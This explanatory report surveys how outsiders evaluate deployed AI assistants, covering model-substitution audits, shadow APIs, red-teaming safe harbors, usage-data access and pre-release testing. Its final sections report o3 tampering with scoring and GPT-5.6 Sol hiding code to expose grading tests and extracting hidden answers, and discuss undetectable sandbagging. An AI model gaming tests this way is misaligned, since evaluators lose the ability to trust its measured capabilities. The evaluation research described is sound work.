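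If the service and the copy run the same model, a reply from the service should resemble the copy's replies as closely as the copy's replies resemble each other, and the distance should be near zero. Suppose that replies within each group match at 30 positions on average (an invented figure). If replies from different groups also match at 30, the distance is 30 + 30 − (2 × 30) = 0. If they match at only 25, the distance is 30 + 30 − (2 × 25) = 10.

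Chance produces some distance even between identical models. To find out how much, the tester can draw both groups from the trusted copy many times and record the distances. Gao and colleagues set the threshold so that a faithful service would exceed it at most 1% of the time. They ran each test ten times and failed a service if it exceeded the threshold at least five times.

In the summer of 2024, a research team tested whether 31 services from nine companies matched the original versions of the four Llama models from Meta that they offered, and 11 failed. All four of Perplexity's services failed, and one was about as far from the original Llama model as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang, a member of the team, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed, but the team did not share its results with the companies before publication.

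Failing the test means a service's outputs differ from the original's, which doesn't necessarily make them less safe. The test also misses some changes. In simulations with about ten replies per prompt, it detected a typical alteration 77% of the time. For closed models such as GPT-5, outsiders have no trusted copy, so they can only compare a service's current outputs with its earlier ones.

Chauvin and colleagues made that comparison cheap enough to run every hour. They send a service the single letter "x" and record the probabilities the model assigns to the first token of its reply. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the method averages them over many requests and reports a change only when the shift is large relative to the service's past variation. Hourly monitoring costs about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and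 colleagues.

The researchers monitored 189 services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 probable changes, or about 0.86 per service per year. All but three involved open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They found none in OpenAI's 19 services. When they asked providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

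This method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. It also needs next-word probabilities, which only 23% of the working services on OpenRouter return and which chat apps don't display. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method for users who see only outputs.

Unofficial resellers are a greater risk. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs". These services resell access to models such as GPT-5, often to people in countries the developers don't serve, and don't document where they get it. Researchers had used them in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Zhang and colleagues sent specially written questions to 24 models from three of these resellers and compared the replies with those of known models. Eleven failed the check. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's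 own API but about 37% through the resellers.

Harmfulness scores measured through shadow APIs ranged from below the official model's score to nearly twice as high, so a safety test through such a reseller could make the named model look safer or more dangerous than it is. OpenRouter is not a shadow API because it discloses where it sends requests.

A dishonest seller could also evade these checks. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers that use a substitute model for only a random share of requests, or that recognize benchmark questions and answer those with the real model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests a method that also estimates the share of requests sent to a substitute.

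### Contracts, bans and the law

Some tests break a service's terms. OpenAI's agreement forbids business customers to bypass safety measures, get around rate limits or reverse engineer the system, yet evaluators often want to know whether someone could bypass the safety measures. Browser automation is the most practical way to test an app at scale, but Wang and colleagues warn that terms of service may forbid it, even for research. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of five developers as of November 2025 and found that they varied substantially in how strict and specific they were.

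A developer can enforce its terms by closing a researcher's account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended, without warning or explanation, an artist who had investigated its image generator for "visual plagiarism". The lost subscriptions can add up to hundreds of dollars, and bans on a credit card or email address make it hard to open a new account.

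Researchers need their accounts for other work, so the threat of suspension also affects what they study. Some choose milder attacks or share their findings only with close contacts. Longpre et al. base this on their own experience and informal discussions with colleagues, and acknowledge that their sample leaves out people whom the rules deterred completely. They give no suspension rate and describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax.

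Two US laws add to the uncertainty. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorization or exceed their authorized access. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who get around technical protections on copyrighted works. Most of Longpre and colleagues' examples come from conventional computer security. The closest AI case they mention is OpenAI's argument that *The New York Times* hacked ChatGPT while gathering evidence for its copyright lawsuit.

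Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing researchers, and it may not cover tests for harmful advice or bias. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, the chief legal officer of HackerOne, which runs reward programs for people who report security flaws, says the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

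In October 2024, the US Copyright Office refused to exempt research on the trustworthiness of AI from Section 1201 of the DMCA, although NTIA had supported an exemption. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes an official who said that the proposal "simply is not within the scope of 1201". According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the head of the Office thought the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their platforms. The refusal leaves researchers without explicit protection, but the Office's reasoning suggests that account bans are a bigger obstacle than copyright law.

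### Safe harbors and flaw reports

Longpre and colleagues want companies to make two promises. A legal safe harbor would commit a company not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws, which usually require keeping sensitive details private for about 90 days. A technical safe harbor would protect researchers' accounts from suspension, or at least give them a transparent appeal. Universities and nonprofits could approve researchers, so that companies couldn't reserve access for those they favor.

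Attackers might pose as researchers to exploit these promises not to sue or suspend them. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on how people behave, so anyone who broke the law or the disclosure rules would lose it. This works well for lawsuits, because a company can examine the facts before it sues, but less well for suspensions, because the company has to react while suspicious messages are still arriving. Longpre and colleagues accept that some researchers may need approval in advance.

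In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal. OpenAI had already widened its safe harbor in response to an early draft, and Anthropic later began paying for reports of certain jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. But *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the seven developers it examined offered comprehensive protection.

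| Company | What its policy offers researchers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Legal protection for research on "model issues" and for some academic safety research | The scope is unclear |
| Anthropic | Rewards for new, widely effective jailbreaks in areas such as biological weapons | Security researchers must coordinate publication with the company |
| Cohere | Permission to stress-test and attack its API | No explicit legal promise |
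| Google | Legal protection for security research | Does not extend to wider safety research |
| Meta | Legal protection for security research | Meta alone decides what counts as good faith |

In January 2026, HackerOne published a standard safe harbor for AI research that companies can choose to adopt. HackerOne says companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, not to take legal action over it, and to support researchers if someone else takes legal action against them. CyberScoop notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of their own programs.

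Researchers also need somewhere to report what they find. Klyman and colleagues say that unclear rules about when and how to disclose a flaw may stop researchers from disclosing it. In March 2026, OpenAI began offering rewards for reports of safety flaws as well as security flaws. The program covers, for example, hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI periodically runs private programs for some of them.

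OpenAI considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. Peart and colleagues found that models miss a crisis when the signs are spread over many turns. This flaw might not qualify because it has no obvious single fix.

### Open-weight models as substitutes

Researchers avoid many of these obstacles when they test open-weight models. They can download the weights and run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't cut off their access or change the model between tests. They can also inspect the model's activations and compare the model before and after safety training. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues thought that most independent attempts to break models targeted Meta's Llama models, for these reasons, or OpenAI's models, because they were widely used and easy to access.

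The largest open-weight models need more hardware than most researchers have. Gao and colleagues point out that most users of Llama 3.1 405B have to rely on a hosting company and have no guarantee that the company is running the original model or will keep it unchanged.

Results from an open-weight model may not apply to a closed assistant, which has different training and extra layers around the model. Successful attacks are the easiest results to check, because anyone with an account can try the same prompts on a current assistant if the terms of service allow it, and some of these prompts also work on closed models. Failed attacks are much less informative. If 10,000 attempts don't break a Llama model, researchers still have to repeat them on Claude to learn whether Claude would resist them.

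A refusal from a closed assistant is hard to interpret. A filter may have blocked the message, the model may have declined, or the app may have cut off the reply, and someone with an ordinary account often can't tell which. If a filter was responsible, the same model might comply in another company's product that doesn't use that filter.

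## Usage records: who can see how assistants are used

Someone with an ordinary account can see how an assistant answers, but not what other people ask it. Evaluators need to know what people ask to estimate the number of failures from a failure rate and to write test conversations that resemble real ones. Developers hold nearly all records of these conversations, and they can analyze them and publish the results. Users can agree to publish their own conversations or donate copies to researchers, and courts and regulators can order a developer to hand over data.

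| Route | Size | Who is missing | Who can read the conversations | Who can check the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis by the developer | 200,000 to 15 million conversations or exchanges per study | Often business customers and people who opted out | A few authorized staff, or nobody | The developer |
| Publication with users' consent | About 1 million conversations in WildChat | People who wouldn't use a free research chatbot | Anyone | Anyone |
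| Donation by recruited users | 145 usable transcripts in a study of companion chatbots | People who don't volunteer, and whatever donors hold back | The research team | The research team |
| Legal compulsion | 20 million ChatGPT conversations in the *New York Times* case | Business and API customers | The parties to the case, under restrictions | The parties to the case |

### Clio, step by step

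Anthropic studies usage with a tool called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the original version in detail.

First, a small model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user is asking for, in at most two sentences. Its instructions forbid names, places and other identifying details. Another program turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, and k-means, a standard method, groups answers with similar numbers into clusters. For each cluster, a larger model reads 50 of the answers and 50 similar ones from outside the cluster, then writes a title and a two-sentence description.

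Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. Another model then removes clusters whose descriptions could identify a person or a small group, and analysts see only what remains. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw conversations contained private information of this kind, compared with 1.5% of the short answers and none of the final descriptions. A model also judged which texts contained private information, but it had scored 98% on examples with known answers.

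Processing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49 at 2024 prices, so computing cost is not much of an obstacle. Clio put 94% of about 19,500 invented conversations with known topics in the right category, and 84% of a second set about harmful topics.

Anthropic also uses Clio for safety investigations, with weaker privacy protections. The company switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorized staff can trace results back to accounts. Tamkin and colleagues compared a model's rating of how concerning each conversation was with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged it. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 across clusters. But the classifiers flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unrestricted roleplay on sensitive themes, and they often flagged harmless statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters.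 Outside evaluators could not have measured these error rates because they can't see the conversations or the flags.

### What developers publish

Most published studies of usage are about work. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares three of them, covering about a million conversations each for Claude and ChatGPT and 200,000 for Microsoft's Copilot. In all three, a model matched conversations to entries in O*NET, a US government database of occupations and their tasks. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, July 2026) covers 15 million exchanges. These categories suit economists, but counting conversations about fixing code or drafting letters doesn't show how many users were in danger.

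OpenAI's 2025 study also left out some of the users who matter most to safety evaluators. According to The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT*, OpenAI removed messages from users who were under 18, were not logged in, or had opted out of training, and from deleted or banned accounts. Evaluators therefore can't use the study to learn what minors ask ChatGPT or what the banned users were trying to do.

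The main exception to the focus on work is OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of several kinds of distress, had clinicians review them, and estimated how often each kind appeared in real traffic. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, a figure that Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* attributes to OpenAI's chief executive. The last column of the table applies OpenAI's percentages to that number.

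| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of possible planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI warned that these estimates might change materially, because small differences in measurement have a large effect when an event is rare. In an invented example, 500 messages in a million show signs of suicidal thoughts, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.05% of the others. It would flag 450 messages correctly and about 500 incorrectly, so the reported share would be almost twice the true one. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to tolerate some false positives, but its post doesn't give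 the detector's error rates, so readers can't correct the estimates.

The same uncertainty affects OpenAI's claim that an update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65% in real use. Even people who can read the conversations disagree about which replies are satisfactory. Clinicians who scored replies for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford, said of such company reports that "there is no independent source to corroborate it" (Guo, *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*).

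OpenAI can also use real conversations to design its tests. For the same update, it built a set of long conversations from real-world scenarios, chosen because the model was likely to fail on them. It estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable. Peart and colleagues had to invent the everyday messages and warning signs in their test of long conversations.

### What internal evaluators cannot see

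An evaluator who works for a developer cannot automatically read users' conversations. At Anthropic, a small number of employees can read them for limited purposes, such as enforcing the usage policy or auditing safety systems. Other staff who use Clio see only clusters, according to *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, a page on Anthropic's privacy site.

Google's analysts faced a similar restriction when they studied requests to Nano Banana, the company's image generator. They could not view individual images or conversations (*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, 2026). Under rules like these, an evaluator may be able to count crisis conversations but not read them to find out where the assistant went wrong.

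Records also expire. In August 2025 Anthropic extended its retention period to five years for consumers who let it train models on their conversations, according to Plushcap (2025), a site that summarizes company blogs. The longer period doesn't apply to consumers who refuse, or to business and API customers. An evaluator who searches old records for early signs of a slow-developing harm may therefore find mostly conversations from people who agreed to training. They may differ from those who refused, since people who discuss their health or their marriage, for instance, might be more likely to refuse.

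Business contracts further limit the available data. Some organizations have "zero retention" agreements, under which the developer doesn't keep their conversations. Anthropic excludes these accounts even from its safety investigations. The 2024 Clio study left out all business and API customers, though Anthropic later analyzed a million API transcripts for a report on economic use, according to The Decoder. But many companies build their own assistants through the API, and if a company has a zero-retention agreement, the model's developer can't review how the company's assistant treats users.

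### Privacy methods and rare events

Clio's minimum cluster size protects users, but it also hides uncommon behavior. Suppose a behavior occurs in 1 of every 10,000 conversations and the minimum is 50. A sample of 250,000 conversations would contain about 25 cases, too few for a cluster of their own. A sample of a million would contain about 100 and cost roughly $490 to process, so a developer can often solve this problem by analyzing more conversations. But no sample size will reveal a single disastrous conversation. Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for finding one example of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behavior is absent.

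Clio's privacy protections are practical measures without a mathematical guarantee. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested them on a local copy of Clio with invented medical conversations. They planted their own conversations in the data and got the published summaries to reveal a target's medical history in up to 65% of cases, knowing only the target's age, gender and one symptom. The model meant to catch private information missed major leaks.

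Anthropic considers such an attack possible but very difficult. The attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing when the study would sample or what it would ask. Those conversations would then have to be randomly selected from a very large volume of traffic and pass human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this protection works only if attackers cannot plant enough conversations, and that outside researchers or their acquaintances may know how a study works. Kairouz works at Google, which uses a rival method.

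That method, *Urania* (2025), relies on differential privacy, which adds carefully measured randomness to an analysis. In its simplest form, the guarantee is that for every possible result,

probability of the result with a conversation included ≤ e^ε × probability of the result without it.

A smaller value of ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. If ε is 1, then e^ε is about 2.7, so a summary with a 1% chance of appearing without a given conversation has at most a 2.7% chance of appearing with it. Nobody can infer much about one user's conversation from the published summary. For the same reason, a single conversation in which an assistant encouraged a suicide would barely affect what an evaluator reads.

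Urania's guarantee covers one conversation at a time, but many people have dozens. For a user with five conversations, the factor rises to e^5, or about 148, so a result with a 1% chance could become a certainty. Extending the guarantee to everything a user has written is an open problem, according to *Urania*. Doing so would generally require more randomness, which would hide more of the rare events.

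### Outside researchers and Claude's records

In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design studies of its usage data: a Stanford laboratory that studies how people work with AI, an Oxford laboratory that studies people's feelings while using it, and METR, which was estimating how much time coding agents save. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes the program as probably the first of its kind. Each group wrote questions for Clio to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. The groups received only the resulting categories and counts.

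Anthropic could review the work for accuracy, privacy, confidential information, and details that might help people break its rules. The researchers were otherwise free to publish findings that embarrassed the company. But Anthropic's own team decided which data to share, and it redacted or removed some of the clusters, usually because they described how users had got around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that this affected between 3% and 4.3% of the conversations in each study. Those conversations include the material that somebody testing the safeguards would most want to see.

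The researchers could not read the conversations to check whether Claude had sorted them correctly. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's data, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Anthropic removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that poor wording had distorted them.

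Even a well-worded question may not measure how common a harm is. If researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however minor. The instructions for describing clusters also favor clear accounts of harmful behavior, so ordinary legal guidance may be labeled "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories to count harms and using the open-ended clusters only to understand what each category contains. It also notes that Clio's published accuracy figures apply to conversation topics. The 2024 paper did not validate Clio's judgments of the assistant's behavior or users' feelings, which a safety evaluator would usually ask about.

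Before it released the data, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from it. They identified none, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, which will also make uncommon uses harder to see.

The program took months and a great deal of staff time. The partnerships began in February, and only Stanford had finished its write-up when Anthropic announced the results in August. Anthropic chose groups it already knew and trusted. It is now asking other researchers what they want to study, but has not said how many it will admit. Embedded evaluators may be able to see internal records that the program doesn't offer.

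### Conversations that users agreed to publish

Anyone can read WildChat, a dataset of chatbot conversations, and repeat an analysis of it. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, collected the conversations by offering two free chatbots on Hugging Face to people who agreed to share what they wrote. The first release covers April 2023 to May 2024. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) calls WildChat probably the best public dataset of its kind, but notes that Hugging Face visitors are likely to be more technical than most users because the site is for machine-learning developers. LMSYS-Chat-1M, which is similar in size, comes from a site where people try out and compare models.

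Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M and found that neither resembled Claude's traffic. WildChat had many requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. LMSYS-Chat-1M had more attempts to test what models would do, including a large cluster of requests for extreme sexual, hateful and abusive content. An evaluator who relied on the mix of conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M would probably overestimate how often ordinary users try to provoke a model, and could easily underestimate how often they confide in one.

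*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses these two sets and a third, ShareChat, which contains conversations that people made public through shared links. The study uses them as evidence of what some people ask, not to estimate how often users in general discuss politics. Anyone who uses them to study crises should be at least as cautious, since few people are likely to make conversations about a crisis public.

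Developers also depend on these sets. OpenAI publishes recurring statistics on ChatGPT use, called OpenAI Signals, with restricted access to the underlying text. According to its *Data download*, OpenAI checked the automated labels against human judgments of WildChat conversations. Using WildChat protects ChatGPT's users, but labels that are accurate on WildChat may be less accurate on ChatGPT, as Anthropic's partners found with Claude.

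The AI Observatory, which Reuel leads with Shayne Longpre, combines seven existing datasets. Guo reports that it contains 24,521 conversations, or 85,633 exchanges, between about 5,000 users and 52 models. It provides the independent comparison that company reports lack, but it is too small for studying rare events. If its users were typical of ChatGPT's, OpenAI's estimated rates would imply about 43 messages with signs of suicidal thoughts and about 9 with signs of psychosis or mania in the whole collection, too few to learn much about any one of the 52 models.

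### Donated conversations

Researchers can also recruit people who already use an assistant and ask for copies of their conversations. This is one of the few ways outsiders can see what happens in the real product, with whatever memory and filters it had at the time.

The method produces small samples. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of how companion chatbots respond to vulnerable users, began with 553 donated transcripts, 496 from Character.AI and 57 from Replika. Removing very short transcripts and roleplay unconnected to the user's real identity left 145. The 98 from Character.AI came from 47 people and averaged 64 turns, much longer than most test conversations. The study also used 386 transcripts from a controlled experiment in which 110 people talked to a chatbot with memory every week for four weeks.

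People who donate transcripts choose what to share, and some of the most important cases may never reach researchers. Someone in the middle of a psychotic episode is unlikely to join a study, and someone who has died can't. Donated transcripts can show that a failure happens and how it develops over a long conversation, but not how common it is.

In 2024 the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US advocacy group, asked lawmakers to protect people's ability to donate their AI conversations, including by using automated tools to copy them from a website. CDT's *Grounding AI Policy* (2024) also recommends that companies report how people use AI in high-risk areas. Automated copying may violate a developer's terms, so legal protection would help, but it wouldn't make the donors more representative.

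### Researcher access under EU law

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act allows approved researchers to request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern "systemic risks", which include harm to minors and to users' mental well-being. The European Commission announced the detailed rules in July 2025 (*Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act*).

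On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot in either category, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). OpenAI had reported 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU. The new duties apply from January 2027, so as of early December 2026 researchers can't yet use Article 40 to demand ChatGPT's data.

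It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that many conversations don't involve a web search. When the Commission designated Snapchat, it included the social network but not private messaging. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If regulators reject this argument, researchers may get data on how ChatGPT chooses news sources but not on how it responds to people in distress.

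Article 40 has a second, easier route for researchers without formal approval, but it covers only publicly accessible data. This route is more useful for studying a social network, where posts are public, than for studying ChatGPT, where most conversations are private.

The approved route has been slow for the services that already fall under it. Applicants must show that the data they want are necessary and proportionate, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a page from Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator that will help supervise ChatGPT. In Germany, applicants had withdrawn six of the eight requests that the regulator received by the end of 2025, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). Eight requests are too few to judge the system by, especially since the detailed rules were only months old. But *Research Opportunities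 and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025), written by researchers who had helped develop the process, also found that significant barriers remained.

### Court-ordered logs

The largest known transfer of ChatGPT conversations to outsiders came from a copyright lawsuit. *The New York Times* and other publishers wanted to see whether ChatGPT reproduced their articles. OpenAI says the *Times* first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, in May 2025. The publishers then asked the court for 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI later objected to handing over even those 20 million.

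eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reports that the magistrate judge rejected OpenAI's objections, finding that the conversations were relevant to the case and that several safeguards protected users' privacy. OpenAI lost its appeal to the district judge. It says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it has complied, and that Anthropic had agreed to produce five million conversations in a lawsuit of its own. In March 2026 the same magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs of ChatGPT's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

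The 20 million conversations are a better sample of consumer use than anything safety researchers have. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes them as a random selection from December 2022 to November 2024 that excludes business, education and API customers. A behavior that occurs in 1 of every 10,000 conversations would appear about 2,000 times. But the publishers may use the data only under tight controls, which OpenAI designed to stop them from copying anything not directly relevant to the lawsuit. A court can compel a developer to share conversations because they bear on a legal claim, but independent safety researchers usually have no such claim.

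### Privacy and public health

Most of the people in these records never agreed to let a stranger read their conversations. They may have described an illness, an affair or a crime, and removing names doesn't always make a story anonymous. Wider access could also cause harm if people in crisis stopped confiding in an assistant or hid how serious their situation was. The court orders have already given users a reason to worry. A lawyer quoted by ABA Journal warned that conversations might be produced in court "regardless of your privacy settings".

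One argument for access is the number of people affected. If OpenAI's estimates are roughly right, more than a million people a week show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in conversations with ChatGPT, and only OpenAI can measure how well ChatGPT responds. CDT argues that researchers have found many risks that AI could pose but can't tell which are occurring. Without that information, a government could focus on a rare harm and miss a common one.

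The privacy objection is strongest against handing over transcripts. A developer could instead publish the share of each kind of conversation, how often its assistant responds badly, and the error rates of the detectors used to estimate both. Outside clinicians could check those error rates by reading a small sample of conversations on the developer's premises, under the same confidentiality rules as its staff. This would expose far fewer conversations than the copyright case did. But people the users hadn't chosen would still read some of their private conversations, so developers would need those users' consent or a clear legal basis.

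Evaluators who write test conversations also need some real ones. Asking for consent is more practical here, since a few hundred varied conversations could improve a test even if they don't represent all users. Anthropic already runs interview studies in which it may share participants' answers with outside researchers, depending on what each participant chooses. A developer could similarly ask people who have been through a crisis to share their conversations, once they are well enough to decide.

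## Case reports: tests before release and reviews of companies' own assessments

Some developers let outside evaluators test a model before its release, and some of those evaluators publish reports on what access they received and what they found. METR has done this since 2023, when it was called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. Its reports show how one team's access changed over three years.

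### GPT-4 in 2023

ARC Evals tested whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself onto new computers without human help. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), ARC could test several early versions of the model but not the final one, and it could not fine-tune any of them. The early versions were ineffective at the task, but the final version could handle longer texts and solved some problems better. OpenAI acknowledged that ARC would have to test the final version, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reliably judge the risk.

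The team tried to make up for the missing access by hand, as its leader, Beth Barnes, described in a June 2023 interview, *Crash Testing GPT-4*. GPT-4 had no good way to use the internet, so a person acted as its browser and carried out its commands. When the model made a mistake that the team thought fine-tuning would remove, someone corrected it and let the model continue. Correcting mistakes this way produces a more cautious estimate of what a model could do, but only if the team guesses correctly which mistakes fine-tuning would fix.

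The same group later compared an early version of GPT-4 with the released one in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). The 12 tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to carrying out a phishing attack. The released version completed a few more of them. The group suggests that OpenAI's further training, meant to make GPT-4 more helpful and less harmful, may have caused the improvement. The early version could also read much less text at once, so training may not be the whole explanation.

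Testing the early version therefore understated what GPT-4 could do. The verdict was probably still right, because the released version also completed only the easiest tasks. The same error would matter much more for a model close to a danger threshold.

### o3 and the dispute over testing time

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety tests. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 had gone through six months of testing, while testers had only days for the new o3 model. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) reports that there were eight sources, all OpenAI staff or outside testers, and that some concerns about GPT-4 had emerged only after two months of testing.

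Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient.

METR's experience falls between these accounts. It received an early version of GPT-4.5 one week before release. It later worked on o3 and the smaller o4-mini for 15 days, according to the system card OpenAI published with the models in April 2025. OpenAI also shared some internal test results and helped METR interpret its own. METR still called the testing period a "relatively short time", in a passage quoted by TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time...*. It had tested the models only with simple scaffolds and expected more elicitation to raise their scores.

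OpenAI's point about automation is reasonable for tests that already exist, since software can run and grade thousands of them overnight. It is weaker for elicitation, because somebody has to work out why an agent failed, change its tools and try again. A tester with a new model and a short deadline has to skip much of this.

The *Financial Times* sources also complained that OpenAI had run its most demanding misuse tests, which involve fine-tuning a model on specially collected data, only on older and less capable models. They also objected that testers often received checkpoints, which are versions saved before training is finished. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. In the system card, OpenAI says it gave outside assessors the launch candidates as well, but METR's results come from earlier checkpoints.

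METR caught o3 cheating in about 1% of its attempts. On one task, making a piece of code run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts, for example by changing the timer. METR saw no sign in o3's outputs that the model was deliberately underperforming, but warned that deliberate underperformance might not be visible in outputs. It thought that detecting it reliably would probably require access to the model's internal reasoning.

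### What government institutes received

The US and UK governments' AI safety institutes tested some models jointly in 2024. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes their October test of a new version of Claude before its release. In December they published a test of OpenAI's o1, again using a pre-release version. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that an updated version might give different results. They called their findings a partial assessment and asked readers not to take them as a verdict on whether o1 was safe to release.

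OpenAI also gave both institutes early access to o3. The US institute tested its abilities in hacking and biology. The UK institute tested its abilities in hacking, autonomy, and chemistry and biology. The UK institute also received an early version of the safeguards, so it could examine some of the layers OpenAI planned to put around the model. This is closer to testing the assistant people would use.

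The institutes had no more right to this access than METR did. The Decoder noted in April 2025 that companies such as OpenAI had made only voluntary commitments to the US and UK authorities. The UK institute is less constrained by money, but it too depends on developers for access to models before release.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: good access, no firm measurement

By June 2026, METR had much better access. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received from OpenAI:

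- the final version of the model and a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), both through an API
- the model's raw chain of thought
- a guide to running the model in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for coding agents
- updated answers to parts of a questionnaire METR had used in an earlier risk assessment

METR now had the final version of the model and could read its reasoning, which filled two of the gaps from earlier years. The list doesn't include fine-tuning, which ARC Evals also lacked in 2023, or records of how people use OpenAI's products.

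METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of software task that the model completes half the time. METR couldn't get a reliable number because the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

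The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts.

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Far beyond what the tasks can measure |

Suppose, for example, that a model makes ten attempts at long tasks. It solves two honestly, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the evaluator discards those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The first two rates are under 50%, so the model's estimated time horizon would be shorter than these tasks. With the third rate, it would be longer.

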